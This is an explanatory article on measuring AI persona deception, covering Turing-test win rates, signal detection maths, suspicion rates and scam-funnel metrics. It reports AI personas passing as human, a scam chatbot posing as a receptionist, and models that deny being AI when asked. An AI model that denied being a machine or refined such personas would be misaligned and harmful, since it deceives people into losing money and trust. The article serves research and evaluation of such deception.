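# Measuring whether an AI persona has deceived someone: humanness judgements, detection, time to suspicion and target actions

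## What a persona evaluation measures

In a persona evaluation, an AI system poses as a person in conversation and researchers score how well the deception works. The persona is the false human identity the system maintains, including a name, a job, a way of texting and a reason for getting in touch. These evaluations draw on two lines of research. One goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed an imitation game in which a machine tries to pass for human over typed messages. The other studies fraud, where the worry is that people will give money, passwords or access to someone who does not exist. Researchers in Turing's line mostly ask people for an opinion about their conversation partner, while fraud researchers look at what people do. A persona can score high on opinion and low on action, or the reverse, so anyone who quotes a "success rate" has to say which part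 of the encounter it measures.

### Who takes part

A lot depends on what the person talking to the AI system knows beforehand. A *judge* must decide whether a conversation partner is human, and so is on guard from the first message. A *target* is the person the persona tries to deceive, and nobody has told the target to look for a machine.

In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge exchanged messages with a real person and an AI at once for five minutes, then picked the one who seemed human. The judges knew that exactly one of the two was a machine. Someone answering a message on a dating app doesn't know whether a machine is involved and usually doesn't consider the possibility. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, argue that judges are therefore harder to deceive, because people in ordinary, half-attentive conversation assume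 that a partner is who they claim to be. That is plausible, but measuring the difference would require a study that tests the same persona on both judges and targets.

Many studies also have a human comparison arm, in which real people do the same task as the AI. If 30% of targets doubt an AI persona, that figure means little unless we know how many doubt a human stranger. The choice of humans matters too. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate the study's lead author and asked his friends which of two chat partners was really him. The friends chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds when the other partner was another friend impersonating him, and chose the same system in 7 of 20 when the other partner was the lead author himself. Those counts are small, and the rounds differed in other ways too.

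### From first contact to loss

A persona harms a target through a series of steps. The target replies to a first message, keeps talking, comes to believe the persona, receives a request, acts on it, and loses something. An attempt can fail at any step, and most fail before the target loses anything.

People who study real scams divide the chain more coarsely. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides it into the ping (cold contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking money). For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam compounds, and they call the stages Hook, Line and Sinker. In one operation they mapped, 87% of the staff worked on Hook and Line, which consist almost entirely of text conversation.

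In one of OpenAI's cases, scammers, very likely in Cambodia, bought social media ads for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where they received both automated replies and messages from human operators using ChatGPT. A "mentor" then pressed them for increasingly large payments. The receptionist never collected the final payment, so an evaluation of its conversations would cover only the early part of the fraud.

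The decision point matters most for loss. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, define it as the point at which the recipient can complete the action the attacker wants. Writing about software that detects faked video and voice, they argue that even a perfect detector may prevent nothing, since the warning can come too late or the recipient can ignore it. The same reasoning applies to a target's own doubts, which come too late to save the money if they arise even a minute after the transfer. Belief also does not determine action, since some people take the persona for a real person and still refuse, while others have misgivings and pay.

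The three families of measure belong to different parts of this chain:

- **Humanness judgements** concern the belief link. They include ratings, yes-or-no verdicts and win rates, a win rate being the share of side-by-side tests in which the judge picks the AI as the human. Usually there is no request at all, and the reply link hardly counts, because the participants have signed up to chat.
- **Detection measures** concern belief as well, but record its failure: how many people come to doubt the persona, and after how many minutes, turns or days.
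- **Target actions** fall at the decision point and after it. Researchers count who clicks, discloses, installs or pays.

Experiments rarely measure whether targets actually lose money, because it would be unethical for researchers to take it. Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day romance-scam trial in which targets did not know that one partner was an AI. Trained university staff played the human scammers, and installing a harmless app stood in for payment.

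### Three beliefs that studies merge

"The target believed the persona" can mean that the target thought the partner was human, was who they said they were, or had honest intentions. Studies often treat these beliefs as one, but they should separate them because one can be true while the others are false. Someone fooled by a human scammer with a stolen photograph is right that the scammer is human, but wrong about the scammer's identity and intentions. Convincing people that an AI persona is human therefore doesn't show that they also believe its claimed identity or trust its intentions. Ho and colleagues define interactive deception as misleading someone about "identity, authority, context, or intent" to influence what they do, a list that does not include being human.

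Jones and Bergen's test concerns the first belief. They say it measures substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. *RealityTest*, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the AI's answers instead. For the benchmark, 784 people wrote down how they would probe a partner they were unsure about. Only 31% asked outright whether the partner was an AI. Others asked whether the partner was married, or proposed a video call, and people were much less likely to ask directly in dating scenarios. When the researchers put direct questions to 17 text models, the share of answers disclosing that the model was an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across models. The benchmark does not measure whether a target would believe a denial.

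The friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' study were judging the second belief, about identity, and their answers separate it from the first, about humanness. They knew that someone would be impersonating the author, but nobody had told them it might be a machine, so they were judges of identity and also targets on humanness. In the rounds that set the system against the author, 13 of the 20 friends correctly picked the author. When asked at the end of the session whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. So at least 7 friends rejected the system as an impostor while taking it for a human. Their complaints about too many emojis, catchphrases at the wrong moment and the lack of the author's usual pushback fit this reading. The friends answered the question about AI from memory, though, and the question itself may have prompted some of the suspicion.

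A target can also test someone's identity without considering whether they are a machine. Ho and colleagues describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which the recipient stopped by checking whether the caller knew something the real executive would know. This kind of check works equally well against a synthetic voice and a human mimic.

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the third belief by removing the other two. Players of its online game question two chatbots about a fictional crime, knowing that both are machines and that one has permission to lie. They picked the liar in 56.6% of games, against 50% for guessing, so knowing for certain that they were talking to machines did little to help them tell which one was honest. The liar's answers tended to be shorter, more hedged and less helpful, and a simple rule based on those habits picked the liar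 75.6% of the time.

### One campaign, four success rates

In an invented example, an AI persona contacts 1,000 people and 200 reply. When the persona asks for money, 120 of them are still talking and have shown no suspicion. Of those, 30 agree to pay and 10 actually pay. Four people could truthfully describe this campaign as follows.

| "Success rate" | Count | 95% confidence interval | What it describes |
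|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 of 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | Payers among everyone contacted |
| 5% | 10 of 200 | 2.7% to 9.0% | Payers among those who replied |
| 8% | 10 of 120 | 4.6% to 14.7% | Payers among those still unsuspecting at the request |
| 60% | 120 of 200 | 53% to 67% | Repliers still unsuspecting at the request |

The top three figures give the same 10 payers as a share of different groups. The 60% has a different numerator, and people can be counted in it without having lost anything. The other 40% did not necessarily see through the persona, because some of those 80 people will have got bored and stopped answering.

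The overall rate is the product of the rates at each link: 200/1,000 × 120/200 × 30/120 × 10/30 = 10/1,000. This limits what a better disguise can achieve. If none of the 200 repliers dropped out or grew suspicious, and the extra 80 people then behaved like the other 120, the number of payers would rise from 10 to about 17. Doubling the number of replies without improving the disguise would raise it to 20.

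Published figures have the same problem. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system in which AI personas pose as gullible victims and write to known scammers to learn which bank accounts they use. The system opened 2,638 conversations. Scammers replied in 1,285 and gave away an account in 466, or 17.7% of the conversations opened. The paper's abstract reports a rate of about 32% for conversations in which the scammer replied, but 466 of 1,285 is 36%. The published 31.74% fits a denominator of 1,468, which is what remains after subtracting the 1,170 conversations that the paper elsewhere counts as unanswered. About half of the addresses with no reply were already dead when the personas wrote to them, and excluding those from the conversations opened would give a rate of roughly 23%.

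Fraud surveys differ just as widely. The BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's *2025 Risk Report* (2026) found that 39.8% of people who reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau's tracker in 2025 had lost money. In *Confident You Can Detect Fraud?* (2026), from the FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the US brokerage industry's regulator, 14% of consumers said they had lost money to financial fraud in the past year, and 90% had received suspicious messages or calls. The BBB figure leaves out everyone who deleted the message and told nobody, as the institute points out.

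Even among people who report scams, which scam looks most effective can depend on whether engagement or loss is measured. FINRA's *These Behaviors Make You a Scam Target* summarises an earlier survey of more than 1,400 of these people, in which 23% had engaged and lost money and another 30% had engaged without loss. The loss rate is 23% of everyone in the survey, or 43% of those who engaged. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* breaks the results down by type. Of the people reached by fake job offers, 81% engaged and 25% lost money, compared with 64% and 32% for fake technical support, so job scams rank higher on engagement but lower on loss.

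The lead on loss may be due to chance, however, since it rests on 106 reports of one scam and 225 of the other. Reports should therefore give each rate with the number of observations behind it and a confidence interval, which is a range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the data. The interval narrows as the number of observations grows. In an all-human round of Wellyanto and colleagues' game, players identified the right person 17 times in 30, or 56.7%, with an interval from 39% to 73%, so they may have been doing no better than chance. Candussio and colleagues' nearly identical 56.6% comes from 415 completed games. If those games count as independent, the interval runs from about 52% to 61%, which puts their players slightly but credibly above chance.

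## Humanness judgements: ratings, verdicts and win rates

Researchers collect judgements of how human a persona seems in three ways. For a *realism rating*, a judge talks to one partner and rates on a scale how human it seemed. For a *verdict*, the judge also talks to one partner but must answer "human" or "AI", and the persona's pass rate is the share of "human" answers. For a *side-by-side choice*, the judge compares the persona with a real person and picks which one is human, and the persona's win rate is the share of comparisons in which it is picked. Pass rates and win rates are both percentages but aren't directly comparable, because a persona with a pass rate of 54% may well lose most of its side-by-side comparisons.

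### Sensitivity and response bias

A judge who answers "human" every time gives any persona a pass rate of 100%. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this habit from the ability to tell people from machines. In this theory, each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how human the partner is. Impressions of real people form one bell curve and impressions of the AI form another, and the judge answers "human" whenever an impression is above some cut-off. *Sensitivity* (d′, or "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. *Response bias* depends on where the judge puts the cut-off. A low cut-off produces many "human" answers for both people and machines.

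Nobody can observe the impressions, but researchers can work back to d′ from two rates. The hit rate is the share of real people whom judges call human. The false-alarm rate is the share of AI partners whom they call human, which is just the persona's pass rate. For verdicts on one partner at a time:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If judges call people and machines human equally often, d′ is 0. The measure of response bias, c, is minus the average of the same two z values. A negative c means the judges lean towards "human".

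Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the proportion of correct answers mixes sensitivity with bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a memory test. One person recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones, so is right 84% of the time. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also half of the new ones, so is right only 74% of the time. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 and differ only in how readily they say yes.

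A side-by-side choice removes the leaning towards "human" or "AI", because the judge has to call exactly one partner human. The judge compares two impressions and picks the stronger. Both impressions vary, so the gap between them has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single impression. That gives:

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

The proportion correct is whatever remains after subtracting the persona's win rate from 100%.

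Ratings can go through the same machinery. Suppose that judges rate 100 real people and 100 conversations with an AI persona from 1 (clearly a machine) to 5 (clearly human), with these invented results:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 3.75 |
| AI persona | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 15 | 3.20 |

The persona's rating of 3.20 means little without the real people's 3.75 for comparison, and even the difference of 0.55 is hard to interpret because it depends on how judges use the scale. If we draw one human conversation and one AI conversation at random, the human has the higher rating in about 52% of such pairs, the AI in 26%, and the rest are ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives the human 63%, an estimate of how often judges would pick the real person if they compared the two side by side. The persona's expected win rate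 is therefore 37%. The 63% is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms for every possible cut-off.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers can also use ratings, but not yes-or-no answers alone, to check whether the two bell curves are equally wide, as both d′ formulas assume. This assumption may not hold for personas, because the human curve comes from many different people, while the AI curve may come from one model following one prompt and so could easily be narrower.

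### Two early tests with one partner at a time

In 2023 AI21 Labs ran an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right in 60% of games with a bot and 73% of games with a person.

With a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, d′ is 0.61 + 0.25, or about 0.87, and c is about −0.18. The players could therefore tell bots from people moderately well, with a slight lean towards "human", although the 60% alone makes them look barely better than chance. The overall 68% also depends on the mix of partners. The three rates imply that roughly six in ten of the games were with people. With an even split, the same players would have scored 66.5%.

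A bias towards answering "human" can look like a lack of skill to anyone who looks only at the bots' pass rates. In the game, overly polite players caught only 52.2% of the bots they met, compared with 60% for all players. But they recognised 80.9% of the people, so their d′ was about 0.93, no worse than average. They were more inclined than average to answer "human", with a c of about −0.41. Players who brought up social media trends showed a similar pattern, catching 55.4% of bots and recognising 79.7% of people.

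Many of the human partners in this game pretended to be bots for fun, so they were not an ideal comparison. Jannai and colleagues found that "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases in messages written by people. This probably lowered the hit rate and therefore d′.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more controlled version, randomly assigning 500 people to five groups. One group played the human partners, and everyone in the other four judged a single five-minute conversation with a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and the real people 67%.

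Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because its 54% pass rate did not differ significantly from the 50% expected if judges were guessing. That standard works only if judges do not lean towards either answer. When GPT-4 is compared with real people, d′ is about 0.34 (0.44 − 0.10), so the judges could tell GPT-4 from a person slightly better than chance. For ELIZA, d′ was about 1.21. If the same judges had met GPT-4 and a person side by side, a d′ of 0.34 would have led them to pick the person about 59% of the time, giving GPT-4 a win rate of about 41%, compared with its pass rate of 54%.

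### The side-by-side test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the journal version of their 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen switched to side-by-side choices. They ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego (average age 21) and then with 158 people (average age 39) from Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge sent the first message in both conversations, could end the round before the five minutes were up, and gave a confidence level and a reason along with the choice. Both partners tried to convince the judge that they were the human. The researchers delayed each AI message according to its length, so that speed would not give the AI away. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of 8 messages over 4.2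 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. It also included recent news, the game's instructions and facts that participants would know, such as their pay or the current course schedule. The persona prompt added the character of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this persona prompt and these two models because they did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The results therefore describe a persona selected for its success, which is reasonable for studying deception, since a scammer would also keep the prompt that worked best.

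| AI partner | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both (games) | 95% interval | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% (254) | 67% to 78% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% (247) | 50% to 62% | −0.22 |
| LLaMa, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% (123) | 30% to 47% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 35% (141) | 28% to 44% | 0.53 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% (133) | 17% to 31% | 1.03 |
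| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 22% (125) | 15% to 30% | 1.11 |

The persona prompt made a bigger difference than the choice of model, changing d′ for GPT-4.5 by about 1.4. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 was only about 0.5 ahead of ELIZA, and its lead was not statistically significant in either group of judges. Bergen remarked in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take. A humanness score therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and a report that "GPT-4.5 passes" or "GPT-4.5 fails" is incomplete without the prompt.

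The test included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention. A win rate near 50% could mean that judges can't tell the AI from a person, or that bored participants are clicking at random. The judges picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so random clicking can't explain the results for the other systems. But ELIZA is easy to identify, so this result doesn't prove that the test could detect a small difference. Among the students, LLaMa with the persona prompt won 49 of 108 games (45%). The 95% interval runs from 36% to 55%, so the students may have been unable to tell LLaMa from a person, or able to pick the person more than 60% of the time.

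### What a win rate of 73% means

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, so judges picked the real person in only 27%. The formula gives d′ = √2 × (−0.61), or about −0.87. Judges who could not tell the two partners apart would have scored 0. These judges did respond to a difference, but they usually took the AI for the person. The players of "Human or Not?" had a d′ of +0.87, so the two groups separated AI from people about equally strongly, but in opposite directions.

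Neither chance variation nor participants mixing up the answers, the two usual causes of a negative d′ according to Stanislaw and Todorov, fits here. The confidence interval is far from 50%, and GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both populations, so chance does not explain the result. The judges also had no trouble using the same buttons to reject ELIZA, which suggests they had not mixed up the answers. In a later 15-minute version, GPT-5 also won more than half its games (59%).

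Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people talk and how AI talks. A persona can match a judge's idea of a person better than an actual person does. Judges who expect AI to be formal, knowledgeable and correct will take a casual, slightly ignorant partner for the human, and the persona prompt asked for such a character. The real people had no instructions to play one. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had posed as introverted 19-year-olds who use slang.

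A win rate of 73% could be a better imitation than 50% or a worse one. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) takes the strict view that, by the logic of Turing's test, a machine's best possible score is 50%. Jones and Bergen answer that real people also differ in how human they seem, so if two people competed, one might well win most of the time. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but a 73% win rate still doesn't mean the persona was indistinguishable from a person. It means the conversations contained a cue that judges tended to misread, and judges who learned to read it correctly would start catching the persona. The judges in this test had no chance to learn because nobody told them after each round whether they had been right.

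The GPT-4.5 persona's 73% could mean that nearly all judges leaned the wrong way, or that a little under half were reliably fooled and the rest guessed. Each judge met the persona at most once, so it is impossible to tell which. LLaMa's average of 56% is close to chance, but the two groups of judges differed. Students mistook it for the human 45% of the time, and Prolific workers did so 65% of the time.

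### What judges go by

Judges in the side-by-side test mostly made conversation. They used small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the partner was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their choices were linguistic style (27%) and conversational flow (23%), and many could report only a gut feeling.

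The most accurate judges were those who typed something bizarre, such as random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may just have been more skilful. In the 2024 test, judges who accused their partner of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but the accusation itself may not have helped them, because some had presumably already made up their minds.

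Some lines of questioning seem to have become less useful. In the 2024 test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, one of the better results. In the side-by-side test, the same questions were among the least useful. The tests used different designs and models, so their results are not directly comparable, but Jones and Bergen plausibly suggest that the models' training data contain a great deal of writing about what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind. Judges who chose someone as the human because of a gap in that person's knowledge were among the most accurate.

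Typos and bad manners misled people in "Human or Not?", whose designers had told some of the bots to make spelling mistakes and use slang. Players identified only 54.7% of bots in conversations where someone commented on spelling, and 52.1% of bots that were vulgar. In the side-by-side test, one judge who picked ELIZA as the human explained that an AI would not be so rude.

Knowing about AI did little to help judges tell models from humans. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, a public online experiment, found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate, but their later tests found no consistent benefit from knowledge of language models or regular use of chatbots. Students may have done better than Prolific workers because they shared surroundings with the people they questioned and could ask about campus lunch spots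 and the latest slang. They also did better with almost every other kind of question, so shared surroundings may not be the whole explanation. Student judges still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

### Judges who only read the conversation

Many people come across personas without talking to them, for example in the replies under a social media post. To imitate this, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 500 transcripts from the 2023 public experiment to 109 students in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. The readers were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original questioners. The gap may show that asking your own questions helps, but it could also reflect differences between the groups, since the questioners had come to the experiment through social media and the readers were psychology undergraduates.

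The 2025 follow-up, *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones), removed that problem by drawing questioners and readers from the same student population at the same time. Live questioners were right in 64% of 616 games and readers in 60% of 2,500 judgements, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readers did about as well as questioners with real people (73% against 71%) but worse with AI (53% against 60%). They were slightly less able to tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.69 against 0.81) and leaned more towards answering "human" (c of about −0.27 against −0.15). The claim that readers do worse than live questioners therefore rests mainly on the 2024 comparison, and any disadvantage from only reading is probably much smaller than the 16 points found there.

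In both studies, readers judged the best persona to be human more often than they did real people, by 78% to 58% in 2024 (d′ about −0.57) and 84% to 73% in the follow-up (d′ about −0.38). So judges can mislabel a persona and a person even when they see them separately. Readers in the follow-up recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they were not calling everything human.

### What humanness judgements leave out

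Jones and Bergen suggest that their 2024 results are a lower limit on how often AI could deceive people in ordinary life, because judges are on guard and targets are not. In the side-by-side test, judges can also compare the AI with a real person, which targets can rarely do.

Other differences could work in the opposite direction. A request for money, which judges never face, might make a trusting person stop and think. Judges also lose nothing if their verdict is wrong. The students in the side-by-side test earned course credit and the Prolific workers earned a fee. Jones and Bergen propose offering incentives in future tests to see whether people judge more carefully when the stakes are higher. A target with savings at risk could also take a day to think or phone a relative, which no judge in a five-minute game can do. These influences may not cancel out, so we can't predict what would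 happen with targets by adjusting a win rate of 73% up or down.

The character that wins the game may also be unsuitable for a fraud. An introverted 19-year-old who types in slang and doesn't know much seems very human to a judge, but would be unconvincing as a bank security official. A target would expect that official to be formal, well informed and careful with grammar, but in the follow-up transcript study, judges' reasons for deciding that a partner was an AI included excessive formality and perfect grammar.

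## Detection rate: who suspects, and how they are asked

A detection rate is the share of targets who come to doubt a persona. Targets, unlike judges, don't give a verdict, so researchers need another way to count detections. They can count *unprompted suspicion*, which is doubt a target voices before anyone raises the question. They can also ask targets whether they had doubts and count *prompted suspicion*. A third measure is *identification after disclosure*, where researchers reveal that one of the target's partners was an AI and count how many targets pick the right one.

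Suppose 100 people each chat with an AI persona and with a human stranger. Four ask the persona whether it is a bot. When a researcher asks afterwards whether they suspected an AI, 25 say yes. When told that one partner was an AI and asked which one, 65 pick the persona. A paper could report any of these figures as its detection rate, and the persona would seem much more convincing to a reader who saw only the 4% than to one who saw only the 65%.

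### Why people seldom doubt without a reason

Timothy Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) offers an explanation for the low first figure. Levine argues that people normally take what others tell them as honest, without considering whether they might be lying. He argues that this habit serves people well, since most of what they hear is true.

People doubt a speaker only when something triggers it, such as an apparent motive to deceive, a manner that seems dishonest, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. If the trigger is strong enough, they examine what they have heard and may then decide it was a lie or go back to believing it. Clare and Levine tested this idea in *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) and found that people seldom considered whether a speaker was honest unless the researchers prompted them.

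The theory is about honesty, but it plausibly applies to humanness too, since most people have had little reason to wonder whether a chat partner is a machine. If so, a detection rate depends on the circumstances as well as on how human the persona seems. A request for money suggests a possible motive for deception, and a news report about AI scams can make the target more suspicious. A clumsy persona that asks for nothing may attract less suspicion than a polished one that asks for a bank transfer.

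### Unprompted suspicion

Researchers usually count unprompted suspicion by searching transcripts for messages such as "are you a bot?" This tends to undercount suspicion, because people may keep their doubts to themselves out of embarrassment or fear of insulting a real person.

Some people raise their suspicions outside the chat. While preparing its RealityTest benchmark, AISI collected Reddit threads in which people asked strangers about someone they were chatting with. One on a dating forum is titled "Am I talking to bots?" and another asks what to do "when you suspect AI". The chats themselves might contain no sign of these doubts. In another thread, a user of the dating app Bumble reported that a match had taken them for an AI bot and stopped replying. A researcher with only the transcript might have attributed the silence to boredom. AISI searched for threads on this subject, so they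 show that hidden doubts exist but not how common they are.

A count of messages can also overstate suspicion, because some people ask whether they are talking to an AI as a joke or a routine check. Researchers have to decide in advance whether to include ambiguous messages, because this changes the count. "Are you real?", for example, might be a question about AI, a stolen photograph or sincerity.

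### Prompted suspicion

Asking people directly brings out doubts they kept to themselves, but it can also create new ones. In Levine's terms, the question is a warning from a third party. Someone who saw nothing odd in a stiff reply at the time may remember it as suspicious once a researcher mentions AI.

Prompted questions can also miss suspicion. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne described a "pact of ignorance" between participants and experimenters. Participants who see through a deception may keep quiet to avoid spoiling the study, and experimenters may not press them for fear of losing the data. A prompted rate can therefore be too high or too low. More specific questions are more likely to plant doubt, and researchers can limit this risk by starting broadly ("did anything seem odd?"), mentioning AI only at the end, and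 recording when the participant first brought it up.

The Personal Imitation Game, in which Wellyanto and colleagues had an AI system imitate the study's lead author, did not follow that order. The 20 friends who took part had known him for 6.5 years on average. They came in pairs and played three rounds. In the first round, one friend decided whether the system or the other friend was the author. The second round involved only humans, to keep up the pretence. In the third round, the two friends believed they were playing together, but each was separately choosing between the author and the system.

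Researchers then interviewed the friends before revealing the deception. The final set of questions opened with "Imagine if one or more of the participants was an AI" and asked whether the friends would have changed their strategy or looked for different signals, before asking whether they had ever suspected an AI. Six of the 20 said they had, but the earlier questions may have prompted some of these suspicions. The researchers asked anyone who said yes to identify the message that made them suspicious. This is a useful check, though people rereading a transcript can find odd messages they hadn't noticed before.

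The game may also have encouraged suspicion because the friends were already looking for an impostor. Reply speed could have been another trigger, but the system took about 25 seconds to reply, close to the human median of 26, and none of the six mentioned its timing.

Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no false-alarm rate (the share of people who suspect an AI when there is none) to compare with the 6 of 20. They could have measured it in their earlier all-human study, in which 30 other people played the game, but they did not ask those players about AI.

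The sample is also too small to estimate any of the study's rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 6 of 20 runs from about 15% to 52%. In the rounds against another friend, the system won 7 of 10 but needed at least 9 wins for the result to differ significantly from 50%. Even if its true win rate were 70%, ten rounds would produce a significant result only about 15% of the time, and the study would need around 50 rounds to have a good chance of showing the difference. The system's 7 wins in 20 against the author don't show that the friends couldn't tell the two apart, since the interval runs from 18% to 57%. A sample of 20 can still show that something happens at all, and here 14 people who knew the author well reported no suspicion that a machine was playing, even after a leading series of questions.

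### Identification after disclosure

A target who has noticed nothing can say so before disclosure, when the question is "is anything wrong?", but has to name a partner afterwards, when the question is "which one was it?" In the invented example, a target who guesses between two partners will be right half the time.

A simple correction removes lucky guesses. If a share *k* of targets recognise the persona and the rest guess at random, the share who answer correctly is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. If 65% answer correctly, *k* is 30%. The correction fails if people have a misleading idea of how an AI talks. In Jones and Bergen's side-by-side test, judges usually picked GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt as the human rather than the real person, so the formula would give a negative *k*.

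Even the corrected 30% is likely to overstate how many people had doubts during the chat. Disclosure gives targets a reason to compare their partners, perhaps for the first time, and a small difference in style may be enough for them to choose correctly. The measure shows whether the conversations contained a clue that people could use after a warning, but not whether they would have used it in time. This may partly explain why suspicion during Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam trial differed from what participants reported afterwards.

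### When people suspect other people

*Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides a false-alarm rate for unprompted suspicion. It covers 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients and a crisis helpline in India from May 2024 to March 2025. Trained human counsellors conducted all of them, and the helpline's rules barred AI assistance. A language model searched the transcripts for clients who explicitly asked whether they were talking to an AI or bot, leaving out ambiguous questions such as "Are you real?" The search found 1,157 such conversations (1.5%).

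The rate for human counsellors rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. If 3% of clients asked an AI counsellor the question on the same line in March 2025, that would be close to the human rate for that month but nearly four times the human rate for the previous June. Researchers therefore need to run the human comparison at the same time as the AI test, with the same kind of people and the same rule for counting doubts.

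About 69% of the suspicious clients first raised the question in the first half of the conversation. In nearly half the cases there was no clear trigger. In the others, counsellors had left questions unanswered, repeated themselves, written impersonally or taken a long time to reply. Busy people following a script may do all of these things, so this behaviour is weak evidence that a target is talking to a machine.

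Some of the 1.5% may not have been mistaken. Many conversations began with clearly labelled automated messages, and some clients may have been asking about those. Shah and colleagues also can't rule out that a few counsellors secretly used AI. Either would make the true false-alarm rate lower than 1.5%, while clients who kept their doubts to themselves would make it higher.

Counsellors reassured 975 of the suspicious clients, and 534 of these (55%) became less suspicious. Another 269 moved on without clearly accepting the answer. Shah and colleagues conclude that reassurance worked much better than changing the subject, which counsellors did in the other 182 cases. But in 133 of those 182 cases, the client probably became suspicious because the counsellor had failed to answer questions, so those conversations may already have been going badly.

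The reassurance in this study was true, but an AI persona can type the same words, so a target may voice doubt, accept a false denial and carry on. Studies should report whether they count people who ever doubted or people who still doubted at the end. On the helpline, clients raised the question in 1.5% of all conversations. In 267 conversations, or 0.35% of the total, the client kept pressing, became hostile or left after the counsellor's response.

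People also give inconsistent reasons for suspecting AI. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), a study of students and Wikipedia editors, some students took friendliness as a sign of AI writing and others took formality. Some pointed to errors and others to their absence. Almost any message could therefore make somebody suspicious. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found reviewers who called books AI-generated when the books could not contain text from a language model. These reviewers seem to have used the term to criticize generic or repetitive writing.

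### How often a suspicion is right

A target who suspects a partner wants to know how likely it is that the partner really is an AI. The detection rate alone can't answer this. The answer also depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common AI personas are. (A false alarm here is a real person whom someone takes for an AI, the reverse of the convention for humanness verdicts.)

Suppose that 20% of people who meet an AI persona voice suspicion, and 2% of people who meet a real person do. These rates are invented, though the 2% is within the range that Shah and colleagues found. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

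| Share of partners who are AI | Correct suspicions | False suspicions | Share of suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,998 | 1% |
| 1% | 200 | 1,980 | 9% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 53% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

Neither the people nor the personas get better or worse at their tasks from row to row. When AI personas are rare, nearly all suspicions fall on real people, because there are so many more of them. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a suspected partner is an AI are the odds before any suspicion multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 20%/2%, so a suspicion multiplies the odds by 10.

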